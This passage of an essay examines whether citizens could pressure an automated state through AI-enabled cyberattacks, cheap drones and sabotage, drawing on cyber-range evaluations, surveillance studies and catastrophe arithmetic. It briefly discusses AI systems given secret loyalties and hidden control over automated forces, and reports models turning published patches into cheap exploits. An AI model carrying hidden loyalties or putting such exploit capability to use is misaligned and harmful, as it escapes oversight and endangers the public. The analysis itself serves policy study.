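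At every difficulty level of AISI's short tasks, from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade of experience, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, open models had lagged closed ones by six to ten months.

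AISI warns that its figures cover only cyber ability, so they don't show how far open models trail in other areas, such as biology. It also warns that the figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Z.ai trained its open model GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, and in August it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. That looks like near parity with a model about four months older. Epoch's estimate of a longer lag is probably a better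 guide to overall cyber ability, because it combines several kinds of test and Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 for this kind of work.

### What the simulated attacks show

A six-month lag matters more when the leading models improve quickly, as they did in 2026. AISI tests how well models carry out long attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

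In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. In May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to solve a range called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

An open model followed within months. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. It was weaker than that one success suggests. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

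UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Results from The Last Ones, a cyber range, can't support a much stronger conclusion, because the range has a planted route to the goal, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. If each attempt independently has a one in ten chance of success, ten attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Failed attempts on the range cost only money. In a real network, an early failure might alert the staff, who could close off the route before the next attempt.

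AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. It took five months to build, and AISI expected it to withstand every model released in 2026. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168.

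The Zero Energy range was still easier to attack than a well-run company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's reservations about the test. The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had switched off some standard Windows protections, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. OpenAI's usual safeguards were also off, though this matters less for open models, whose safeguards AISI found barely hindered them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI nevertheless regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do, because they might have done better with better tools, a larger budget or a human guide.

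If open models stay six or seven months behind, one of them could solve a network like Zero Energy in 2027. Whether that would help citizens depends on how much stronger real networks are by then.

### When more searching helps the defender

In a 2019 paper, AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how the offense-defense balance changes as both sides invest more. This balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent on attack. In their simple models, extra investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

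In a ground invasion, for example, the attacker can't do much if both armies are tiny. If both grow, the attacker may be able to break through a section of the border that the defender can't cover. If both become very large, the defender can cover the whole border.

Software has a similar pattern because a program contains a limited number of flaws. An attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. When both sides search a little, the attacker may find nothing. When both search moderately, each finds a good number of flaws, and some of the attacker's will probably be new to the defender. When both search very thoroughly, the defender finds nearly all of them.

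A small illustration, again with made-up numbers, puts this together with repair. Suppose a program has ten flaws. The attacker finds any given flaw with probability a and the defender with probability b. If the defender finds it, there is a probability r that the repair is on the target's computer before the attack. If all these chances are independent, the attacker has at least one usable flaw with probability

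1 − (1 − a(1 − rb))¹⁰

| Case | Attacker finds each flaw (a) | Defender finds each flaw (b) | Repair arrives in time (r) | Attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both search a little | 5% | 5% | 100% | 39% |
| Both search moderately | 50% | 50% | 100% | 94% |
| Both search very hard | 99% | 99% | 100% | 9% |
| Both search very hard, slow repairs | 99% | 99% | 80% | 90% |
| Defender has the better model | 50% | 99% | 100% | 5% |
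| Defender has the better model, slow repairs | 50% | 99% | 80% | 67% |

If repairs are instant, better models eventually make the program safer even when both sides have them. If one repair in five arrives late, almost all of that benefit disappears. If half or more arrive late and both sides search equally hard, extra searching helps the attacker at every level of searching. A better model helps the defender a lot, but it can't make up for computers that nobody updates.

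Assuming that the two sides find flaws independently probably overstates attackers' chances. If similar models tend to find the same flaws, a defender who searches first with a better model will already have found most of what an open model finds later. Assuming that the number of flaws is fixed has the opposite effect, because programmers keep adding new code that contains new flaws. A company could search its old software thoroughly and still stay in the middle of the curve if it released new software fast enough.

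### Repairs and the people who install them late

The best evidence that defenders can use AI well comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws, which Anthropic says is more than all sources had reported in any single month of 2025. After Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives equal prominence to two reasons for the increase: better models, and its engineers' improved methods for directing them and filtering out false alarms.

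Software makers used to accept that they would never find every flaw, so they tried to make exploits too expensive for all but the richest attackers. Mozilla argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders now have a chance to win "decisively". (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before its maker has a fix.) Fixing 423 bugs in a month makes Firefox safer, but it also shows how many there were to find, so it doesn't settle whether Mozilla is right. Only a later fall in discoveries would suggest that few bugs were left.

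Epoch AI's study of Firefox that autumn is less encouraging. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 access to security repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It reports that the model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each, and that the attack needed only one click from the user. The Russian article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that each exploit took 12 to 48 hours. The cost is far below the price that was supposed to keep out all but the richest attackers. For each release, the model also rediscovered and used a flaw that nobody had published, months after Mozilla's large burst of repairs.

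Some of the same study's results favor defenders. After the researchers reported the unpublished flaw, Mozilla fixed it in its next release. The model kept finding that same flaw, which is some evidence that different AI searches tend to find the same flaws, though a single model might be expected to repeat itself. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Google's Chrome browser and failed. A more capable model might succeed, but for now the outcome seems to depend heavily on how a company builds and delivers its software.

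A published patch helps attackers work out what the flaw was, which puts people who install it late at risk. Anthropic's Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of the 18 recent Firefox patches it was given. It did the same with 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, even though Microsoft doesn't publish that code. When defenders use AI to patch hundreds of flaws a month, they protect people who update quickly but give attackers hundreds of clues about how to attack those who don't.

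Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, which limits what defenders gain from the lag in open models. Suppose a company finds a flaw six months before any open model could. It can quietly fix its own systems in that time. But if other people use the software, the company has to send them the patch, and attackers can start studying it at once. Those users then have only days to install the patch before attackers may be able to exploit the flaw.

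### What the state's head start is worth

States and large companies get the best models first. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to a group that included Amazon, Apple, JPMorgan and two security companies, and OpenAI followed with a special cyber model and a program called Daybreak, according to *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*. The programmer who blogs at jyn.dev credits Daybreak and Anthropic's similar Project Glasswing with helping companies, governments and charities fix flaws before open models could find them, but still thinks the situation is bad, because almost anyone with some savings can now run GLM-5.3-Flash day and night.

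Lee Klarich, technology chief at the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimated that organizations had three to five months to get ahead of attackers. He has a commercial reason to stress urgency, but his estimate isn't far from the lags AISI and Epoch measured. AISI also treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

Early access also gives companies and governments some control over who can defend themselves. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their most capable cyber models. A ministry or a bank is likely to qualify, but an opposition movement might not. Even if it did, it would have to identify itself to a company that the government can pressure.

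The state's other advantage is compute, which lets it run more copies of a model and also makes the same model more capable. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes an experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex up to ten million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) to retry tasks it had failed. The length of task it could complete half the time, measured by how long an expert would need, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A state that can afford long runs on every important system it owns will find flaws that a citizen running the same model on a small budget will miss.

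Citizens can rent computing power, and at $1,000 an exploit they wouldn't need much. But a government can ask a cloud company who its customers are. It is safest for a dissident to run a model at home, but the full GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip caught up with the best models within a year. So running a model privately may add several months to the six- or seven-month lag of open models generally.

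Citizens also can't do much to close the gap themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that people who download a model can't improve on it as a leading AI company could, because that takes so much compute. They can adapt it to particular tasks, but they still depend on companies for new models. The post also predicts that governments will ban open models once hackers have used them to do enough damage. If that is right, an attack serious enough to worry a ruler could cut off the supply of new models.

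The state has these advantages, but it also has far more to protect. Its tax, pension and hospital systems may be decades old, written in languages few people still know, and no longer repaired by their makers. AI could help to rewrite them, but a ministry can't switch off its pension system for a month to test the new version. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the National Cyber Security Centre advised British organizations after the Zero Energy result to take such legacy systems offline and to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The advice is sensible but probably hard to follow, since most organizations that still run old systems depend on them.

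States are still vulnerable to cyberattacks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The article does not establish that the attackers used open models or won any concession.

The balance therefore probably differs between systems. Attackers are likely to keep their advantage for some years against old software and organizations that update slowly. Defenders may gain the advantage wherever they can search for vulnerabilities with the best models, fix them quickly and employ people to watch the network. An automated state built mostly from new systems could be much easier to defend than today's governments, which rely on software accumulated over decades.

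### Who gets hurt when an attack succeeds

A ruler who couldn't protect everything and cared mainly about keeping power would first protect its data centers, its weapons and the systems that bring in its money. Hospitals, schools and small firms, which often have old equipment and few security staff, would come later. Attackers using open models could then do plenty of harm without being able to damage what the ruler values most. The most a ruler would concede depends on what it expects to lose itself, so citizens' leverage could shrink even while they could still do one another a lot of damage.

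The 2017 WannaCry attack came close to this pattern. Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier, but many organizations hadn't installed it. The attack disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England and forced them to cancel thousands of appointments. The British state was never in danger, and patients bore much of the harm.

In 2022 the criminal gang Conti tried to coerce Costa Rica's government. It attacked the finance ministry and several other public bodies, disrupted tax collection and customs, and demanded $10 million, which it later raised to $20 million. It also urged Costa Ricans to pressure their government into paying. That appeal failed, and the government declared a national emergency and refused to pay. The attack also hurt businesses that needed to move goods through customs.

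Other victims have paid. Two city governments in Florida paid about $1 million between them in 2019 to recover their data, and the American insurer UnitedHealth paid $22 million in 2024 after an attack on one of its companies delayed prescriptions and payments to hospitals across the country. The money went to the attackers, and the public gained at most a quicker return to normal.

The recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions shows how people who live on state payments could suffer before a ruler does. Engadget describes the attack as AI-powered and reports that some of the department's online services were down for days. The department pays state pensions and benefits, so many people who rely on those services have little other income. If AI took most jobs, far more people would be in that position.

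Disrupting hospitals and pension payments would work best as leverage against governments that care about their citizens, and those are the governments that citizens have least reason to threaten. Such a government may make concessions to keep these services running, while a ruler who doesn't care can let them fail and blame the attackers.

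## Drones, surveillance and the guarding of an automated economy

Well-armed governments have often fallen because their own soldiers and police stood aside. A ruler guarded by machines would face much less of this risk. The ruler could also use cameras and AI analysis to detect trouble early, and cheap robot guards to protect the data centers and power supplies that the economy needs.

### How the police in Leipzig came to stand aside

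In the autumn of 1989, people in the East German city of Leipzig marched every Monday against the communist government. On October 9 the authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen to stop that day's march, and hospitals prepared for casualties. About 70,000 people came, far more than the authorities had expected. Some militiamen had refused to report for duty. Six well-known residents, including three local party officials, had issued a joint appeal for calm. The city's acting party chief called Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer, and let the march go ahead.

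The next Monday's crowd was much bigger. The party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, two days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on November 9.

Nobody ever found out whether the men in Leipzig would have fired. Officials at several levels doubted they would, or didn't want to be responsible for a massacre, and that was enough to prevent a crackdown. A ruler who depends on people to use force has to worry about such hesitation throughout the chain of command.

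Refusal protects a crowd only if enough people refuse and the ruler can't replace them in time. In Beijing a few months earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against demonstrators. The party replaced him, later imprisoned him, and sent in soldiers who killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

### Guards that don't refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over society without any sudden takeover by AI. It argues that relying on human soldiers and police limits what a government can do to its people. A government can't do too much harm to its security forces, or to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or let someone else do so. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both checks. The paper adds that a state with sufficiently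 advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. Its citizens might enjoy very low crime, but they would have lost revolution as a last resort.

This is close to Drago and Laine's objection that AI could make revolt hopeless. It assumes forces that no state has yet, and drones and robots still need people to build, repair and command them. But suppose a few hundred technicians and officers replaced an army of 100,000. One who changed sides could do the ruler much more damage than a soldier who defects now. But the ruler could also watch a few hundred people closely, pay them very well, and choose them from places where nobody was protesting, which would probably make defection less likely overall.

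In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the same change from the perspective of someone trying to seize power. They point out that coup plotters have needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could replace those people. They worry about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems given secret loyalties during development, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems.

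Their report suggests that a ruler with automated forces would still have to fear whoever built or maintained them. A soldier who refused to fire in Leipzig might have had a sister in the crowd. The ruler's fear of engineers should reassure citizens less, because an engineer with a hidden way to control the drones doesn't need the public's support.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, with independent audits to check that they do. This could restore something like a soldier's refusal, and it might even be more reliable because the threat of a court martial wouldn't affect a machine. But anyone with access to the software could remove the rule. A ruler might be able to update 100,000 drones overnight, far faster than he could persuade 100,000 soldiers to follow illegal orders. Citizens would therefore have to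 secure these protections, and independent control over updates, while they still had some other leverage.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) raises a similar worry about the civil service. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at essentially all mental work.) Bullock, Hammond and Krier think that if AI runs government agencies, control will naturally pass to a very small group unless someone deliberately builds in ways for other people to have a say. Officials can hold up a cruel policy by losing a file or leaking a document, even when no soldier has to decide whether to fire. Automating their offices would remove this check as well.

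### Why early detection hurts large groups most

Protests often grow because people join once they see enough others taking part. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a simple model of this in 1978. In a group of 100 people, one will protest alone, another will join if one person is already protesting, another if two are, and so on up to someone who needs to see 99. All 100 end up in the street. But if the police quietly detain the person who was waiting for one other, only the person willing to protest alone comes out, because everybody else is waiting for at least two people.

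Real crowds contain many people with similar thresholds, so one arrest rarely matters this much. But the model explains why a state could gain a lot by identifying the people who tend to join early, even if it can't change anyone's opinion.

The economist Timur Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People had hidden their opposition from the government and from one another, so they didn't know how many others agreed with them until the crowds appeared. A ruler who could read everyone's messages might know how widespread the opposition was before the citizens did.

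Better surveillance hinders large groups that plan in secret more than small ones. Suppose each member independently has a 1 percent chance of giving the plan away before the group acts. A group of five then keeps its plan secret 95 percent of the time, and a group of 100 does so 37 percent of the time. If better surveillance raises each member's chance to 5 percent, those figures fall to 77 percent and 0.6 percent.

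Surveillance would especially weaken disruption as leverage because it would break up the large organizations that could make a demand and call off the attacks if the ruler agreed. Individuals and tiny groups would be more likely to evade it, but they can't speak for anyone else. The ruler would still suffer some attacks but would have hardly anyone worth bargaining with.

Some police forces already use AI to act before a protest. Moscow's metro has a facial recognition system for paying fares. According to a study summarized in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, police have used the system to identify people who took part in earlier anti-government protests. The study classifies this as "anticipatory repression".

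### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best statistical evidence. It combines news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts, and identifies the contracts in which local police and other security agencies bought facial recognition. About a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, or threats, such as to boycott.

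They first asked whether unrest led the authorities to buy more AI. They compared each prefecture (a unit of local government, usually a city and its surroundings) with itself over time, allowing for nationwide changes. When unrest was one standard deviation higher (roughly 18 more episodes), purchases of facial recognition in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher (roughly 0.7 more contracts). Purchases of surveillance cameras rose by about twice as much in standard deviations. Most of the increase in AI purchases came just after the unrest and little came before, which suggests that officials were reacting to events.

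It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because places with more unrest buy more of it. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. They used a statistical method to select, from 18 weather measures, the conditions that best predicted where unrest would occur when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested whether the same kind of weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI.

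| What the local government had already bought | Effect of one standard deviation more on the unrest that came with favorable weather |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition for the police | Reduced by about a quarter |
| Facial recognition and cameras together | Reduced by half or more |
| Cameras alone | No effective reduction |
| Facial recognition for other agencies, such as hospitals | No clear reduction |

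The last row helps rule out the possibility that places buying a lot of AI were simply better governed. Beraja and colleagues also found that more past unrest did not, by itself, change how a place responded to the weather.

These results are better evidence about sudden flare-ups than about the general level of unrest. In average weather, police AI by itself made almost no difference, and places with more AI and cameras together had somewhat more unrest, probably because they had bought the technology in response to it. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their data end in 2020, so they provide little evidence about what newer systems can do.

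The study also found that a year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrolling. This is a small step toward what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since fewer officers would be there to face a crowd and decide what to do.

Unrest also helped the companies that sell the technology. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about 10 more software products, or 49 percent more. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A protest that worries officials in one city can therefore help fund tools that other governments later use against their own citizens.

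Chinese citizens have still managed to protest. In November 2022, after a deadly apartment fire in Urumqi, crowds in many cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns. People were reacting to the same news at the same time, so the police had little planning to discover. The government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks, though it was already struggling with a fast-spreading variant and a weak economy. The police then traced some of the protesters, partly through their phones. Surveillance may be much better at preventing organized campaigns than sudden outbursts, but an outburst is harder to repeat if the police visit the people who took part.

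### Whether citizens could stay hidden

AI makes surveillance cheaper because nobody has to watch the footage. Bullock and colleagues think this could lead to "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes even trivial offenses every time. Their example is a 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software, which rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Traffic police can overlook the habit in people, but regulators could see it in every car that ran the software. A hostile government could also use perfect enforcement against its critics, because almost everyone breaks some rule and the police could always find a lawful reason to arrest someone.

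Citizens could also use AI to hide. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race", with governments trying to make society easier to read and others using AI to disguise their identities, money and messages. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than governments could make sense of. Electronic payments exposed transactions that cash had hidden, but cryptocurrencies then gave some people a new way to hide them.

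Mistakes also limit surveillance. Suppose a country of 10 million people contains 100 plotters, and a system correctly classifies 99 percent of plotters and 99 percent of everyone else. It would flag 99 of the plotters, along with about 100,000 innocent people. A government that needed those people at work would have to be careful about arresting them, but a ruler of an automated economy would lose little output by detaining them all, and so could use a much less accurate system. The detentions might still drive families into opposition, as happened in past insurgencies when armies punished the wrong people.

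Bullock and colleagues also consider the opposite danger. They borrow Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies live in a narrow corridor between a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to control, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or provide services. If AI spreads faster among private groups than in government, it could help insurgents and weaken the state. This would help citizens with open models only up to a point, because a state too weak to stop attacks may also be too weak to collect the money for a basic income and pay it out.

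### Drones in Myanmar's war

Cheap drones are the strongest counterexample to the idea that military technology now favors the state. Ukraine has used them to hold off a much larger army, but it is a state with factories and rich allies, so Myanmar is a closer example of citizens opposing their own government.

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021. Huge crowds protested, and many public employees went on strike. The army shot protesters, and some of the survivors took up arms, often with help from ethnic armies that had fought the government for decades. The army had jets, helicopters and artillery. The resistance had none of these, but from about 2022 it used cheap commercial drones effectively, and the army was slow to take them seriously.

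In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies attacked across northern Shan State in Myanmar, near China, making heavy use of drones. Within a few weeks it took well over 100 posts from Myanmar's army. More than 2,000 soldiers surrendered in the town of Laukkai in January 2024. That August the alliance captured Lashio, the first time the army had lost a regional headquarters, and the army lost a second in the west in December. A BBC study at the end of 2024 estimated that the army fully controlled only 21 percent of the country.

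By then the army was adapting. It had begun conscripting young people in 2024, and it bought many drones, mostly from China, and equipment to jam its opponents' drones. China restricted exports of drones and parts that might reach the resistance, and pressed the ethnic armies near its border to stop fighting. One of them handed Lashio back to the army in April 2025. That autumn the army took about three weeks to recapture Kyaukme, a town on the main road to China that its opponents had needed much longer to capture. By 2025 ACLED, an organization that tracks violence in conflicts worldwide, ranked Myanmar third in recorded drone activity, after Ukraine and Russia.

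The army has not won the war. The Arakan Army, one of the three allies, still held most of Rakhine State in the west at the end of 2025. But the resistance had lost much of the advantage that drones first gave it. The party backed by the army easily won elections that began that December and excluded the main opposition.

Drones explain only part of this. Conscription gave the army more men, and Chinese pressure might have forced a ceasefire in the north even without drones. But cheap drones did help the weaker side for the two or three years that the army ignored them. Once the army took them seriously, it could buy far more. This fits Orwell's condition that a simple weapon helps the weak only while there is no answer to it, although here the army's answer included the same weapon.

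China also had influence as the supplier, because both sides depended heavily on its products and it could decide which side got them easily. Nobody controls the supply of an open-weight model this way once it has been released, but a government could restrict the chips that run it, much as China restricted drone parts. The army also used its machines alongside tens of thousands of conscripts, many of them unwilling, whom an automated army would not have needed.

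### Sabotage around Berlin

An automated economy would need few workers but a great deal of electricity and many computers. A large AI data center can use as much power as a city while employing only a few hundred people. Losing one would be expensive, so it might seem to give saboteurs the kind of leverage that miners and railway workers once had. A few recent cases show what such physical damage has achieved politically.

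In March 2024, an arson attack cut the power to Tesla's car factory at Grünheide, near Berlin. A far-left group calling itself Vulkangruppe, which opposed the factory, claimed responsibility. Production stopped for about a week, and Tesla put the cost in the hundreds of millions of euros. Two months later the local council approved Tesla's plan to expand the factory. Residents had voted against the original plan in February, before the attack, and Tesla had since agreed to clear less forest.

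Vulkangruppe also claimed responsibility for an arson attack on January 3, 2026, that left about 45,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses in southwest Berlin without electricity in freezing weather. Some did not get power back until January 7, in the city's longest power cut since the Second World War. It was the second large blackout caused by arson in Berlin in four months. In its letter, the group condemned fossil fuels and the energy used by AI, and apologized to the area's poorer residents.

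The attack won no concession on energy or AI. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation, and the government offered a reward of up to €1 million for information. Later in January the German parliament passed a law that requires operators of essential services to protect them better. An EU directive had required such a law well before the fire, so the attack at most sped up its passage. The mayor also lost some public standing after admitting that he had played tennis on the first day of the blackout. A ruler who never faces voters could ignore such a loss.

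Most of the harm fell on people with no say in energy policy, much as it did when cyberattacks hit British hospitals and benefit services. The ruler of an automated state could give the state's data centers backup power and leave households waiting for their electricity to return.

Losing a week of production at Grünheide was a serious cost to a very large company, but it changed nothing the attackers cared about. The company could expect the power to come back, and giving up the expansion wouldn't have guaranteed an end to the attacks. Two cases are too few to show that such attacks never work. Officials also have reason to deny giving in to sabotage, so quieter concessions might go unnoticed.

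### Drone strikes on data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The damage disrupted cloud services in the region, including some used by banks. Amazon advised customers to move their work to data centers elsewhere.

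Iran, a state with its own drone industry and years of preparation, launched the strikes as part of its retaliation across the Gulf. They show that an attack can disable a modern data center, but not that citizens could carry one out. We also cannot trace any political result to the strikes, because they were a small part of a much larger war.

Amazon's advice to its customers suggests that computing, unlike the mining at Panguna, can be moved. A company with spare capacity can shift it to another country within hours or days. A ruler with many data centers might therefore lose fairly little from an attack on one. A small state that relied on a single site would have much more to lose, but it could also concentrate its guards there.

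Automation would make guarding cheaper. Today a company that wants to watch a site around the clock has to pay several shifts of guards, some of whom will be tired, bored or sympathetic to protesters. If drones and cameras did the work for a fraction of the price, the ruler could protect many more places and would be willing to concede less to avoid an attack. Citizens could buy cheap drones too, but the ruler could afford far more.

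## Why the same capability is a danger of catastrophe

Cheap guards and better software would let an automated state withstand most small attacks, so to threaten it, citizens would need to be able to do far more damage than an arsonist can. If AI models gave them that ability, anyone else who downloaded the same models would have it too, whatever their aims. The result could be catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause mass deaths or lasting damage to a whole society.

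### Why a rifle needed a crowd behind it

One person with a rifle can kill several people, and occasionally a head of state, but can't hold off an army. Rifles threatened governments only when thousands of people took them up together. Somebody had to recruit those people, feed them and stop them from going home, which is hard to do for a cause that hardly anyone supports. The size of a revolt, like that of a strike, therefore showed the ruler roughly how many people supported it. Well-organized minorities sometimes won, but a tiny faction with an unpopular aim rarely did.

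Suppose that in a country of 50 million people, 10 million want a basic income and 500 want to abolish computers. If a serious threat takes thousands of armed people, the ruler only has to worry about the first group. If one person with a capable model can black out a city, the ruler has to worry about both groups and can't satisfy both, because computers produce the income that the first group wants.

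Each faction would then have something close to a veto, which it could use against an elected government as easily as against a tyrant. The 500 could punish a government for a policy that 40 million people had voted for. The ruler could infer from a threat that somebody was angry enough to attack, but not how many people agreed. Leaders of a mass movement also lose followers if they go too far, a restraint that someone acting alone doesn't have.

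### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose N people each have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability q of using it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With a million holders and a q of one in a million, the chance of at least one attack in a year is about 63 percent. Almost every holder is harmless, but on average one attacks each year, and the chance of ten years without an attack is about 1 in 22,000. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilization can last once thousands or millions of people have the power to end it.

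The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows q. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Case | Holders | Yearly chance that each attacks | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Few people able to use the capability | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| Holders much less likely to attack | 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 9.5% |
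| Defenses stop 99% of attacks | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 9.5% |
| Chance is either zero or 2 in 1 million, and nobody knows which | 1 million | 1 in 1 million on average | 43% | 50% |

The starting case assumes that all holders are equally capable. But most people who download a model lack the skill, money or equipment to do anything terrible with it, so N should count only those who could succeed. That number may be small now, but it would grow if better models made up for more of the missing skill. Skilled people are not always safe, either. The FBI concluded that a scientist in the US Army's biodefense program mailed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

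The starting case also leaves out defense. If police work, vaccines and backup systems prevent 99 percent of attempted catastrophes, the yearly risk falls from 63 percent to 1 percent. But if nothing else changed, the risk over a century would still reach 63 percent.

Independence is the hardest assumption to assess. If a war or a crackdown provokes many holders at once, attacks will cluster in a few years, and more years will pass without one. But one attack may inspire others, which raises q itself. Uncertainty about q has an effect similar to clustering when q is the same for everyone. In the last row of the table, the yearly risk is lower than in the starting case because there is an even chance that nobody would ever attack. Differences between holders raise the risk. If one person in a million is certain to attack and the rest never would, the average q is still one in a million, but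 the risk is 100 percent.

A concession would lower q for people whose grievance it addressed. If they accounted for half the danger, satisfying all of them would reduce the yearly risk in the starting case from 63 percent to 39 percent. After paying for a basic income, the ruler would still face a catastrophe in about two years out of five.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had been easy to make from just a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed, whatever governments did to keep the method secret. We were lucky that a bomb needs material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world is governed very differently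 by then. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade.

Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true. The hypothesis rests on three features of the present world. States can't reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve their shared problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He lists ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen among their possible motives.

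Several hundred people could ruin a civilization without cooperating, if each destroyed a city for his own reasons. Borretti sees the difficulty of acting together as one of the main limits on citizens' power. That difficulty makes it harder for citizens to get something in return for holding back, but it doesn't protect anyone from mass destruction.

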